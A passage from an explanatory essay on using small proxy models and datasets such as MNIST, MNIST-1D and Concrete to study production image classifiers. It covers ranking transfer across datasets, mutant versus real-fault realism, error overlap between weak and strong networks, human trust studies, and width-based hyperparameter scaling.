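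The most surprising difference between MLPs and CNNs is how they respond to batch size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by adjusting its weights after each small batch of examples. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and SGD tends to reach some of them rather than others. Theorists call this tendency the implicit bias of SGD, and they often study it in MLPs. In CNNs, small batches tend to produce networks that do better on new images, and engineers have worked hard to preserve that quality with larger batches. But Bachmann and colleagues found that in MLPs, larger batches gave clearly better results at every length of training, even though the networks trained on small batches received more updates.

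They think this casts doubt on using MLPs as a proxy in research on implicit bias. The doubt seems fair, but they pretrained their MLPs with an optimiser called LION, which computes its updates differently from plain SGD, so the optimiser may account for some of the contrast with CNNs. They also note that research on transformers has come to similar conclusions about large batches, so on this question an MLP may be a better proxy for a transformer than for a CNN.

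Later papers have extended the use of MLPs. *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) describes a training technique that adds inductive bias to a plain MLP in varying amounts, so that researchers can see whether a result depends on the amount. An intermediate amount may work best with moderate computing power, though the experiments are all fairly small. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, compared MLPs with transformers at in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. The MLPs did about as well on synthetic tasks with the same computing power. Tong and Pehlevan say it remains unclear how the two compare at scale on real tasks, so the study shows another behaviour that MLPs are capable of but doesn't add evidence that they match production models.

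### Capacity

The effect of a network's size depends partly on its training set. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data often falls, rises around the point where the network can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. Near that point, called the *interpolation threshold*, the network has effectively only one way to fit the data, so a few wrong labels can make its predictions on new data much worse.

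Greydanus reproduced this pattern on MNIST-1D. With the usual classification loss, the threshold came at 4,000 parameters, the number of training examples. With mean squared error, it came at 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of classes. A CNN had a much less pronounced peak in the same place.

If the first rule also holds on MNIST, the TensorFlow tutorial's MLP is close to the threshold, with 101,770 parameters for 60,000 images, or 1.7 per image. The popsicle-stick model has about 970 training images and about 12,000 parameters per image. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because a pretrained network starts from weights that already work and fine-tuning may change them only slightly. Still, a study of wrong labels on the tutorial's network could easily overstate the harm such labels would do in the factory.

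### Dataset

In Greydanus's tests on MNIST, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels with no middle layer, got 94% of the digits right, while an MLP and a CNN both got more than 99%. On MNIST-1D, the linear classifier scored 32%, the MLP 68%, and the CNN 94%. The difference between the best and worst methods was about five points on MNIST and 62 on MNIST-1D.

Beebe, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*, note that MNIST digits of the same class have similar pixels, so a program can often classify a new digit by finding the most similar training image. In MNIST-1D the nearest neighbours often belong to other classes, so a network has to learn more useful features. But when they tried newer kinds of convolutional network on it, the best two came close to perfect accuracy within 2,000 training steps, compared with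 96% for the human expert in Greydanus's study. With accuracies this close to the maximum, MNIST-1D can show little difference between good CNNs, though it still separates MLPs from CNNs well.

Even when a dataset shows clear differences between methods, the best method on it may not be the best elsewhere. Greydanus used a program to design a new activation function for a network on MNIST-1D, and the function beat the standard ones by over five percentage points, according to Beebe and colleagues. When Greydanus tried it in CNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ranked in the middle.

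In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2022) tested on a much larger scale whether results on one dataset can predict the best design for another. They drew 500 CNN designs at random from a broad family and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. All 500 needed about the same amount of computation, so none could rank higher just by being bigger. They then compared the designs' rankings across datasets using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

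| Dataset | Content | Classes | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with an ImageNet subset of similar class count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | museum beetles | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 | coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | common objects | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete | cracked or intact concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
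| Natural | landscapes and buildings | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline | scenes with or without power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

For the power-line task, picking a network design at random would have worked better than following the ImageNet ranking. Visual similarity between datasets is a poor guide to whether their rankings will agree. Designs rank almost the same on beetle specimens as on ImageNet, although the images look very different, while the ranking on CIFAR-10 is unrelated to the ImageNet ranking even though the two datasets show similar kinds of object.

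The number of classes explains part of this. When the researchers cut ImageNet down to 100, 10, 5 or 2 classes and compared each dataset with the closest version, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to about 0.5. A version with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each raised the correlation much less, so most of the improvement came from having fewer classes, not fewer images. Depth seems to be involved too. The best designs for ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total, while the best for Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 had fewer.

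The Concrete figures are weak evidence, because nearly every design was almost perfect on that dataset. Training was also short and basic, with only ten passes through ImageNet. Even so, matching the number of classes is an easy precaution. A researcher whose target model sorts products into good and defective should probably not test methods on all ten MNIST digits.

In *A Reflection on AI Model Selection for Digital Agriculture Image Datasets*, Ockerman, Wu and colleagues asked whether farmers could use MNIST and CIFAR to select a model instead of testing every candidate on their own images. They ranked four well-known CNNs on four standard datasets and four agricultural ones. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet gave identical rankings, but all four agricultural datasets gave different ones. On pictures of leaf damage, the bottom two networks on CIFAR-10 took the top two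 places, giving a rank correlation (ρ) of −0.6. The rankings also differed among the agricultural datasets, so a farming benchmark isn't automatically a better guide than CIFAR. With only four networks, small chance differences in accuracy can change the whole order, so the study is better treated as a warning that rankings may not transfer than as a measurement of how well they do.

Neither experiment shows whether a higher ImageNet score makes a fine-tuned model better at a practical task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six datasets collected for practical purposes, and tuned the settings carefully for each. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, a ten-point higher ImageNet score was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points on images of human proteins and 1.1 points on photographs from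 wildlife cameras. On the other four tasks, which included skin cancer and diseased cassava leaves, the gain was half a point or less.

A flat line like this could just mean that every model has reached the best possible score, as would happen on MNIST. Fang and colleagues checked this on a dataset of eye scans. Larger images, more augmentation and extra data raised ResNet-50's score to 0.896. With the same changes, ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The winner of a public competition on that dataset scored 0.936, so there was still room to improve, but using a better ImageNet architecture didn't help.

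Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, compared 46 pretrained models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising individual beluga whales. The rank correlation (ρ) with ImageNet accuracy was 0.55 overall and 0.42 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65) among models above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens concludes that ImageNet picks the worse of two models in this higher-scoring group about 30% of the time. This estimate uses the formula ½(1 − ρ), which is correct only if Kendall's τ replaces ρ. As τ is usually smaller than ρ, the true share is probably higher. Stevens also kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their features, so full fine-tuning might change the ranking.

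There is also good evidence that model rankings can carry over from one dataset to another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost exactly the same order on datasets such as CIFAR-10. It also describes newer collections on which accuracy dropped sharply but the ranking stayed stable. In one comparison in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which tests models on newly collected images, none of the thirteen most accurate models moves by more than one place. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on two close variants of ImageNet, but only about 0.6 for variants made of sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult pictures.

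Differences in the datasets and models help reconcile these results. Fang and colleagues surveyed the twelve datasets in the Kornblith study and found that all of them came from the web, as ImageNet does. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate tools for choosing pretrained models, points out that one model often wins on nearly every task, and that it is often a larger version of another model in the test. A ranking like that will look stable on almost any dataset. Tuggener and colleagues removed this effect by holding computation constant, and their rankings were much less stable.

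Studies that look only at the best models have the reverse problem, because any correlation weakens when the models are close together. The flat slopes that Fang and colleagues found are better evidence than the low correlations, since narrowing the range doesn't by itself flatten a slope. A ranking from one dataset seems reasonably safe when the new images are of a similar kind and one candidate is much stronger than the other. Neither condition holds when researchers compare two similar methods on Fashion-MNIST and hope to advise a factory.

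### Training regime

Small proxies usually start from random weights, while both inspection systems above started from pretrained ones. Pretraining raised the six-block MLP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.4% to 91.5% with no change to its design, and it can also change which design is best. Fang and colleagues report that the correlations in the Tuggener study were higher when the networks were fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. A comparison between networks trained from scratch may therefore show differences that would shrink or disappear in a fine-tuned target.

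The amount of training data can change a finding in the same way. Greydanus found that pooling, the step that shrinks a feature map, helped CNNs when training examples were few but not when there were more. MNIST has about 60 times as many training images as the popsicle-stick dataset, so a researcher who tested pooling on all of MNIST might wrongly advise the factory not to use pooling.

Researchers can match most of these conditions with little effort. They can download pretrained weights, cut the training set to the size of the target's, and copy the target's data augmentation. Compression is also easy to apply to a small network, but its effect may depend on the network's size, so researchers need to interpret results from a compressed proxy more cautiously.

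### A worked choice between two proxies

Suppose the engineers at the popsicle-stick factory suspect their inspectors of labelling some defective sticks as good. They want to know how many more defects the classifier misses if a tenth of the defective training images have the wrong label. The factory won't release its pictures, so outside researchers need a proxy. The original dataset has 700 good and 512 defective sticks. Four-fifths of the images are for training, so a tenth of the defective training images is about 41 wrong labels.

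The first candidate is a small CNN trained from scratch to tell fours from nines in MNIST, with a tenth of the nines labelled as fours. The second is a pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned on 970 pictures from the public Concrete dataset, with a tenth of the cracked pieces labelled as intact.

| | Factory model | MNIST proxy | Concrete proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 | small CNN | ResNet-18 |
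| Starting weights | pretrained | random | pretrained |
| Training images | about 970 | about 11,800 | 970 |
| Parameters per training image | about 12,000 | about 60 | about 12,000 |
| Classes | good, defective | four, nine | intact, cracked |
| Images | printed wooden sticks | handwritten digits | concrete surfaces |

The MNIST proxy would be enough to show that wrong labels can make a classifier miss things, but the engineers already suspect that and want to know how large the effect is. The Concrete proxy is clearly better for measuring this because, according to the table, its only major difference from the production model is the images. Saving computing power is little reason to prefer MNIST, since fine-tuning ResNet-18 on 970 pictures should take minutes on one graphics card. The researchers can therefore train it dozens of times with each set of labels.

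The Concrete proxy may be too easy. The networks in the Tuggener study made almost no errors on this dataset, and if that is still true with 970 training images, a small increase in missed cracks would be hard to detect. The researchers should first fine-tune a few networks on the correct labels, and switch to a harder dataset if the networks miss almost no cracks. The steel images that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya used can't simply replace the Concrete images, because they all show a defect and answering the factory's question requires a "good" class. The Concrete images are also fragments of just 458 photographs, so the researchers should split them by photograph. A random split would put pieces of the same wall in both the training and the test set and make the task look easier than it is.

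Neither proxy reproduces the conditions on the production line, where the popsicle-stick model's score fell by half. The researchers can get some idea of how much this matters by testing the networks on the original concrete pictures and on blurred and darkened copies. In the steel experiment, mild degradation of this sort lowered accuracy from 99.26% to 87.78%, and stronger degradation lowered it to below 40%. If the wrong labels cause far more missed cracks on the degraded pictures than on the clean ones, an estimate of their effect based on clean pictures will probably be too low for the production line.

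## Making the network imperfect on purpose

In the popsicle-stick example, the researchers added wrong labels because they were studying wrong labels. Many other studies only need a network that makes enough mistakes, so the researchers introduce whichever defect is easiest. But different defects cause different mistakes, so a tool that explains or repairs one flawed network's errors may fail on another network that is equally accurate.

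### Ways to weaken a network

The simplest method is to stop training early, as Arachne did. Its under-trained CNN made 8,844 errors on Fashion-MNIST, of which 818 were shirts labelled as T-shirts. If it had confused every class with every other class equally often, there would have been only about 98 errors of this kind, so under-training seems to have left it especially bad at separating similar classes. Most of these errors are also temporary, because full training reduced them to about 114. A repair method that fixes them may only be doing what longer training would have done.

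Developers sometimes get the length of training wrong in practice. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) collected 86 reproducible faults in neural-network programs and their data, and 17 involve a badly chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data).

Researchers can also reduce a network's capacity by giving it fewer layers, filters or units before training. More training won't remove the resulting errors if the network is too simple to represent the differences between the classes. Qi and colleagues treat overly simple CNNs and underfitting ones as separate types of weak model. Their third type is the overfitting CNN, which has memorised its training images and does badly on new ones. An overfitting network may make too few training errors to test a method that repairs them.

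If researchers damage the data instead, the errors depend on which images they change. Suppose that, among images with a certain appearance, a fraction *s* are shirts and the rest are T-shirts. A network that has learned these frequencies answers "shirt" when *s* is above 0.5. If the researchers randomly relabel a share ρ of all shirts as T-shirts, only (1 − ρ)*s* of these images still have a shirt label, so the network now answers "shirt" only when

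s > 1 / (2(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.625. The network's answer changes only for ambiguous images, where *s* is between 0.5 and 0.625, and it still classifies obvious shirts correctly. But website sellers probably mislabel mainly shirts that look like T-shirts. If they mislabel 60% of the shirts in that ambiguous group, the threshold for the group is 1.25, which no image can reach, so the network calls every shirt in it a T-shirt. The same number of wrong labels can therefore cause more errors when concentrated on similar-looking items.

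This calculation assumes that the network learns average frequencies. A network with enough capacity to memorise individual labels may also make scattered errors on images that resemble a mislabelled one, so the same defect can produce different errors in a small network and a large one. The choice of images also matters when deleting data. Deleting a random tenth of the training set should slightly reduce accuracy overall, while deleting most of the coats should make the network miss coats in particular.

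Changing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), has less predictable results. A small change may have no measurable effect, and a large one can stop the network from learning, so researchers have to look for a value in between. DeepCrime, a tool that creates mutants automatically, searches for settings that make the mutant detectable, but not trivially so.

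With all of these methods, the network adapts to the defect while it trains. Researchers can also alter a network after training by adding random noise to its weights, silencing some of its units, or removing a layer. This takes little computing power, and the researchers know exactly which weights they changed. But developers don't normally damage finished networks, so it's less clear what real problem the errors represent. The closest equivalents are probably memory faults and compression, though compression usually changes most weights slightly, whereas silencing a unit removes its effect completely.

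### Comparing mutants with real faults

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether mutants made before training or those made after it behave more like real faults. They used 86 real faults from four public collections. CleanML supplied 19 faults in tables of data, such as duplicates and missing values. The other 67 came from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML, and most are mistakes in training programs. Many faults combine several mistakes. Across the whole set, 34 faults involve hyperparameters, 33 involve an activation function, and 20 involve the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce.

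For each fault, the researchers trained a faulty version and a fixed version, then made mutants of the fixed version, which they call the original. They used DeepCrime, which has 24 *operators* (rules for inducing a defect), to make mutants by changing the data or training program and retraining. To make mutants after training, they used eight operators from DeepMutation++. They ran it once with its default settings and once with a range of settings that altered between 1% and 100% of the weights or units. Both times, the tool discarded mutants below a quality threshold. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, compared with 30 and 16 for the two DeepMutation++ set-ups.

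They trained each version five times to allow for random variation, and compared each faulty or mutant network with one of the original networks. A test input *kills* the altered network if the original classifies it correctly and the altered network gets it wrong. The *killing probability* of an input *t* is the share of runs in which this happens:

KP(t) = (number of runs in which t kills the altered network) / n

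where n is 5. Let KP_M be the killing probability for a mutant and KP_F the killing probability for the real fault. The study's two measures of realism are

coupling strength = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ KP_M(t)

IoU = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))

where each sum covers all test inputs. IoU stands for intersection over union. Here is an example with four inputs:

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
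|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The coupling strength is 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57, and the IoU is 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44.

Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. It can be high simply because the real fault is severe. If a fault makes the network fail on 5,000 of 10,000 test images in every run, and a mutant fails on only 100 images, all among those 5,000, the coupling strength is 1 but the IoU is 0.02. IoU is the better measure of whether two networks make the same mistakes.

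With only five runs, even a perfect mutant would usually score below 1. Suppose every test image has a 20% chance of killing the mutant and a 20% chance of killing the real fault, and all runs are independent. The five-run estimates for the two will still differ by chance. With many images, the expected IoU is about 0.36 and the expected coupling strength is about 0.52. If both probabilities are 50%, the scores rise to about 0.60 and 0.75. The mutants in this study may therefore be more realistic than their low scores suggest.

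Ahmed and colleagues took the median score of each type of mutant for each fault, then compared the medians across all 86 faults. The effect size *r* in the table is 0 if neither type tends to score higher, and 1 if the same type scores higher on every fault.

| Comparison | Coupling strength: r | Coupling strength: p | IoU: r | IoU: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training vs after training (default settings) | 0.758 | < 0.001 | 0.845 | < 0.001 |
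| Before training vs after training (range of settings) | 0.467 | < 0.001 | 0.623 | < 0.001 |
| After training: default settings vs range of settings | 0.140 | 0.295 | 0.241 | 0.069 |

Mutants made before training were clearly more realistic on both measures. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median IoU for 64. These counts are slightly inflated because the researchers awarded ties to them, and seven faults produced scores near zero on both measures. The tie-breaking rule doesn't change the effect sizes.

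The individual operators varied less than this suggests. On coupling strength, the best operators applied before training were removing the validation set (images set aside to monitor training), changing the batch size, and removing a layer's bias terms, all with medians of around 0.60. The best operator applied after training was silencing units, at about 0.50. On IoU, the operators applied before training ranged from about 0.15 for changing how the weights are initialized to 0.25 for changing the dropout rate. Inverting the output of some units after training scored about 0.17 or 0.18, higher than the worst operator applied before training, although Ahmed and colleagues describe mutating before training as better in every case. The operators that remove, add or duplicate a layer after training generally did worst.

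Removing the validation set had one of the highest coupling strengths, even though it often changes the trained network very little. Its IoU was only mid-range, so the high coupling may be because a mild mutant makes a few errors and a severe real fault happens to cause those errors too.

Researchers who use mutants in place of real faults should generally make them before training if they have time. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this took about 60 to 150 times as long as altering finished networks, but it is often still practical on a small proxy. However, median IoUs of 0.15 to 0.25 are low even after allowing for the small number of runs, so most mutants don't closely reproduce a real fault's pattern of errors.

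The study is less useful for some popular defects. None of DeepCrime's 24 operators removes layers or units, so the study did not test capacity cuts before training. Both types of mutant scored lower on CleanML than on the program faults, with IoU below 0.4 throughout. These low scores are a reason for caution about mutants that imitate bad data, but they aren't direct evidence about mislabelled images, because the CleanML faults are problems in tables, such as duplicates and outliers.

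The networks in the study are also small, with between 3 and 29 layers. All of the CleanML networks are three-layer MLPs. At least 26 of the 86 faults involve well-known image datasets, 15 of them MNIST. The 29-layer network recognises facial expressions and was trained on only 3,350 images. The study therefore shows that mutants of small networks partly resemble faults in small networks, but the same comparison on a large production classifier might give different results.

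Damaging some of the networks did not change their accuracy. Three faults share an artificial dataset with two clearly separate patterns, and almost every mutant trained on it reached perfect accuracy, as the original did. In one DeepLocalize fault, one class was so much more common than the others that the original, the faulty network and the mutants all had identical accuracy and loss. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking for such problems before making any mutants. When accuracy is perfect, they suggest also looking at the loss, the network's confidence and its results on each class, any of which may reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the accuracy.

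### How real the real faults are

A comparison with real faults is only as good as the collection of faults. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five such collections, including DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML. They excluded 185, some because the link to the source was dead and others because they weren't really faults, and then checked the remaining 305 against four conditions:

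- The faulty code matches the code in the original report.
- The fix matches a fix in the original report.
- The training data match the data in the original report.
- The training data are realistic.

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. The faulty code matched in 161 cases and the fix in 222, but both matched in 127. Among the three collections that Ahmed and colleagues also used, 42 of 142 faults (30%) met all four conditions, including only 2 of the 36 from DeepFD.

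The problems often come from the source of the faults. About 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The posts often leave out part of the code or the dataset, so the people who built the collections had to fill the gaps. In one post, a programmer's digit classifier was only 10% accurate. According to the accepted answer, the cause was probably a typing mistake that rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. DeepFD's version of the fix also changes the batch size and two activation functions, including one change that Jahangirova and colleagues consider inappropriate for digit classification. A tool that correctly finds the typing mistake might therefore score lower for missing changes that the programmer never needed.

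Another post asked about a program that predicts the toxicity of chemicals. Without the dataset, DeepLocalize arranged the list of correct answers shown in the post into eight columns and used it as training data. In other cases it reduced the number of epochs or the amount of data, which gives the network a second reason to perform badly. The same problem arises when researchers stop training early and then plant another defect in the same network, because a fault-finding tool may correctly report the short training instead of the planted defect.

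Jahangirova and colleagues then ran the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each. For faults that lower performance rather than crash the program, they required a statistically significant improvement and that the worst fixed run be at least as good as the best faulty run. They dropped the two conditions on training data for one collection, whose faults occur when the layers' dimensions don't match, which gave them 90 faults to try. They reproduced 49 of these (54%), and 46 of those behaved the same way in every run. In nine of the failed reproductions from defect4ML, the fixed version was not significantly better than the faulty one.

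They conclude that building faults from incomplete posts isn't very different from making mutants by hand. If so, Ahmed and colleagues were partly comparing automatic mutants with handmade ones. DeepCrime's operators came from interviews with developers and studies of faults on Stack Overflow and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). The fault collections come from the same two websites, so some of the resemblance between DeepCrime's mutants and the real faults is probably due to their shared sources. The 86 faults aren't fully independent, because 34 of the 52 faults in DeepFD come from the same posts and code changes as faults in DeepLocalize. The preference for mutants made before training still seems right, since that is when developers make most of these mistakes, but the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

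Existing mutants also fail to reproduce many kinds of fault. DeepCrime could fully recreate only 62 of the 305 real faults (20%), even with several operators applied in turn. The figure rises to 43% if we exclude two collections that DeepCrime was never likely to match, one of faults involving mismatched dimensions and one covering software it doesn't support. DeepCrime also normally plants one defect at a time, but 38% of the real faults combine several.

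New tools can perform differently on mutants than on real faults. In *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults*, Wardat, Le and Cruz (2023) trained a fault-finding network on DeepCrime mutants of models from the website Kaggle. It was more accurate than earlier tools on mutants but only about as accurate as them on real-world faults, possibly because it had learned what DeepCrime's mutants look like. Tools can also do worse on mutants. Jahangirova and colleagues describe an evaluation in which repair tools did better on real faults because the mutants were versions of more complex networks with larger training sets.

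### Whether a weak network makes the same errors as a strong one

Studies often target an accurate model that makes a few persistent mistakes, rather than one with a fault in its program. Ahmed and colleagues' measures don't cover this case. They count an input as killing a network only if the original network classifies it correctly, so they leave out every image the original gets wrong. They show whether two damaged networks make similar mistakes, but not whether a damaged network makes the same mistakes as a good one.

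When the proxy is much less accurate than the target, most of its errors must be on images that the target classifies correctly. On 10,000 test images, a proxy with 92% accuracy makes 800 errors and a target with 99.5% accuracy makes 50. Even if the proxy also gets all 50 of those images wrong, they are only 6.25% of its errors, and the target classifies the other 750 images correctly.

This limits what a good result on the proxy can prove. Suppose a method repairs 720 of the proxy's 800 errors, or 90%. The 80 it fails to repair could include all 50 that matter for the target. It would have to repair more than 750, or 93.75%, to guarantee repairing even one of those 50. The result probably wouldn't be that bad in practice, but images that a strong network gets wrong are likely to be harder to repair than average.

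The Arachne experiment on Fashion-MNIST is a more extreme case. Full training leaves about 114 errors, so at most 1.3% of the under-trained network's errors could be among them. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether the search can change a chosen prediction, but it provides little evidence about the errors that remain after full training.

As with coupling strength, the direction of the comparison matters when measuring how many errors two models share. On 10,000 test images, a 92% accurate proxy makes 800 errors and a 99.5% accurate target makes 50. If these errors were unrelated, the models would share about four by chance (800 × 50 / 10,000). If they instead share 30, that is 60% of the target's errors but only 3.75% of the proxy's. The proxy would then be a fairly good way to find images that the target might get wrong, although the target would classify 770 of the proxy's 800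 errors correctly. The proxy's errors would also be a poor source of typical examples of the target's errors. Researchers should report both percentages and the number of shared errors expected by chance.

The errors of a weak and a strong network probably overlap more than chance would predict, because a smudged digit or a wrongly labelled test image is difficult for any network. But a strong network's errors aren't always a subset of a weak one's. Qi and colleagues point out that a weak CNN may do better than a strong one on some classes, and give this as a reason to patch the weak model instead of replacing it. Overall accuracy doesn't show such differences, so researchers should also compare the errors class by class.

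A researcher who needs errors like the target's can often get them without weakening the network. The researcher can train the proxy fully many times with different random seeds and pool the errors. Twenty networks with 50 errors each provide 1,000 errors, although many will involve the same images. If the method under test needs a single network with many errors, the researcher can fully train a copy of the weakened proxy and report separately on the errors that both versions make. The researcher can also use a harder dataset, although this changes the task.

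The overlap matters less if the researchers don't study individual errors. Comparing two training datasets, for example, may only require that the better one for the production model is also better for the proxy. Even proxies with accuracy near chance can sometimes be informative.

### When people judge the errors

The error rate can also directly change the result when a study measures people's opinions of a classifier. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments in which a total of 349 participants judged whether a classifier had labelled MNIST digits correctly. Some participants also saw similar digits from the training data as explanations, which made the misclassifications seem more correct. When more than 4% of the items were errors, participants trusted the classifier less and considered it less correct and less reasonable.

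Because their CNN made errors only about 1% of the time, the researchers varied the error rate by choosing how many of its mistakes to show, without weakening the network. The 165 people in the first experiment saw error rates of 3%, 30% or 60%, and the 184 in the second saw 4%, 12%, 20% or 28%. Neither experiment tested rates between 4% and 12%, so the drop in trust could begin anywhere in that range, not precisely at 4%.

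The error rate is itself a treatment in this kind of study. If a researcher wants to know how explanations affect trust in a production model with 0.5% errors, but uses an under-trained proxy with 15% errors to save time, the high error rate will probably lower trust regardless of the explanations. It could also change the effect of the explanations, since people who expect mistakes may read them more carefully.

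Researchers find it hard to avoid showing participants too many errors. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English-speaking participants 21 digits from MNIST and 21 from Kannada-MNIST, which has the same format but uses numerals from a southern Indian script. The CNN was about 96% accurate on both datasets. If the 21 items had been chosen at random, about 42% of participants would have seen no errors in a given dataset. The researchers therefore trained the network several times to collect enough errors, and showed 9 misclassified digits in every set of 21, an error rate of 43%.

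Participants recognised 77% of the errors on the familiar MNIST digits but only 43% on the Kannada ones. They also mistook about 10% of the correct Kannada classifications for errors, compared with under 1% for MNIST. These figures exclude neutral answers. Results from studies that use MNIST to test explanations may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar subjects, because nearly everyone is an expert at reading digits. Someone checking a production model's decisions about an unfamiliar subject may be more like the participants who were looking at Kannada.

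The percentages can be misleading at a realistic error rate. With the study's mix of items, about three-quarters of the Kannada classifications that people identify as errors are errors. If the same people checked 10,000 classifications from a model that is 99.5% accurate, they would find about 22 of its 50 errors but would also reject about 990 correct answers, so only about 2% of their objections would be right. This assumes that people judge each item the same way when errors are rare, which is doubtful because trust changed in the earlier experiments. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), a related journal article, also found that trust fell as people saw more misclassifications.

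Researchers could include one group that sees errors at the production model's actual rate, even if this requires more participants or longer sessions. If that is too expensive, testing several error rates would at least show whether the effect of the explanations changes as errors become rarer.

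## Varying size, architecture and random seed

A result from one small network could depend on that network's size, architecture or random seed. Researchers can check this without using the production model by repeating the experiment on other small networks. This can show early on that a result is fragile, but according to König and colleagues, only experiments at the larger scale can prove that it transfers.

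### Building a size series

A *size series* is the same experiment repeated on networks of several sizes. In the invented shirt-label study, relabelling a fifth of the shirts raised a small CNN's error rate on coats from 12% to 17%. Suppose the researchers repeat this with CNNs of three sizes, training 20 networks on each set of labels at each size:

| Parameters | Coat errors, original labels | Coat errors, altered labels | Increase in points | Relative increase |
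|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 28% | 8 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 14% | 4 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 7% | 2 | 40% |

The effect halves in percentage points with every tenfold increase in network size, but it is constant as a proportion of the network's existing errors. The better measure depends on the question. A website's operators need percentage points to estimate how many extra coats it will misfile, while a theory about how wrong labels cause errors may be about proportions. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever one looks stable.

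A change of sign shows up on either scale and is more serious. If deleting suspicious images works better than retraining the last layer in small networks but worse in larger ones, researchers can't recommend either method without stating the network size.

The gaps between sizes also matter. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, so these networks have about 0.2, 2 and 17 parameters per image. If Greydanus's rule for MNIST-1D also holds here, the interpolation threshold, where wrong labels can do unusual harm, lies between the sizes of the two smaller networks. The effect might rise and then fall between those sizes, and testing only three sizes would not reveal it. Adding networks with 30,000 and 60,000 parameters would take little computing power.

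Differences between seeds can also create an apparent trend across sizes. In Kitkana and Arora's subliminal-learning experiment, students that differed only in their seeds scored from 26% to 76%. With that much variation, a researcher who trained one network per size could find a rising, falling or flat trend by chance.

Researchers should vary size and architecture separately. A comparison of LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 covers three sizes but also three designs, so either could explain a shrinking effect. Testing two designs at three sizes each, with two groups of 20 networks per combination, takes 240 training runs, which is practical with small networks. Architectures have no natural order, so researchers can't extrapolate a trend across them and can only check whether the effect has the same sign and roughly the same magnitude in each.

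### Rescaling the settings with width

Researchers usually vary size by changing a network's *width*, the number of units or filters in each layer. Most weights connect the units of one layer to those of the next, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

A learning rate that suits a narrow network may be wrong for a wide one. A unit with *n* inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. If the inputs are each about 1 in size and the initial weights are random, positive and negative products largely cancel, and the sum is about √n times the size of a typical weight. Programmers usually make the initial weights about 1/√n in size, which keeps the sum near 1 at any width. The changes during training don't cancel, because each weight moves in the direction that pushes the output the desired way. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate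 η at every step, so one step can shift the sum by about nη. If η is 0.001, the shift is 0.064 with 64 inputs but about 1 with 1,024 inputs. To keep the shift the same, the researcher has to divide the wider network's learning rate by 16, the ratio of the two widths.

That rule is for middle layers trained with Adam. The first and last layers need different rules, and so does plain SGD. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a full set of rules, known as μP, which sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to its width. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry used μP to train image classifiers of very different widths with the same basic settings, including a maximum learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR and 0.5 on ImageNet.

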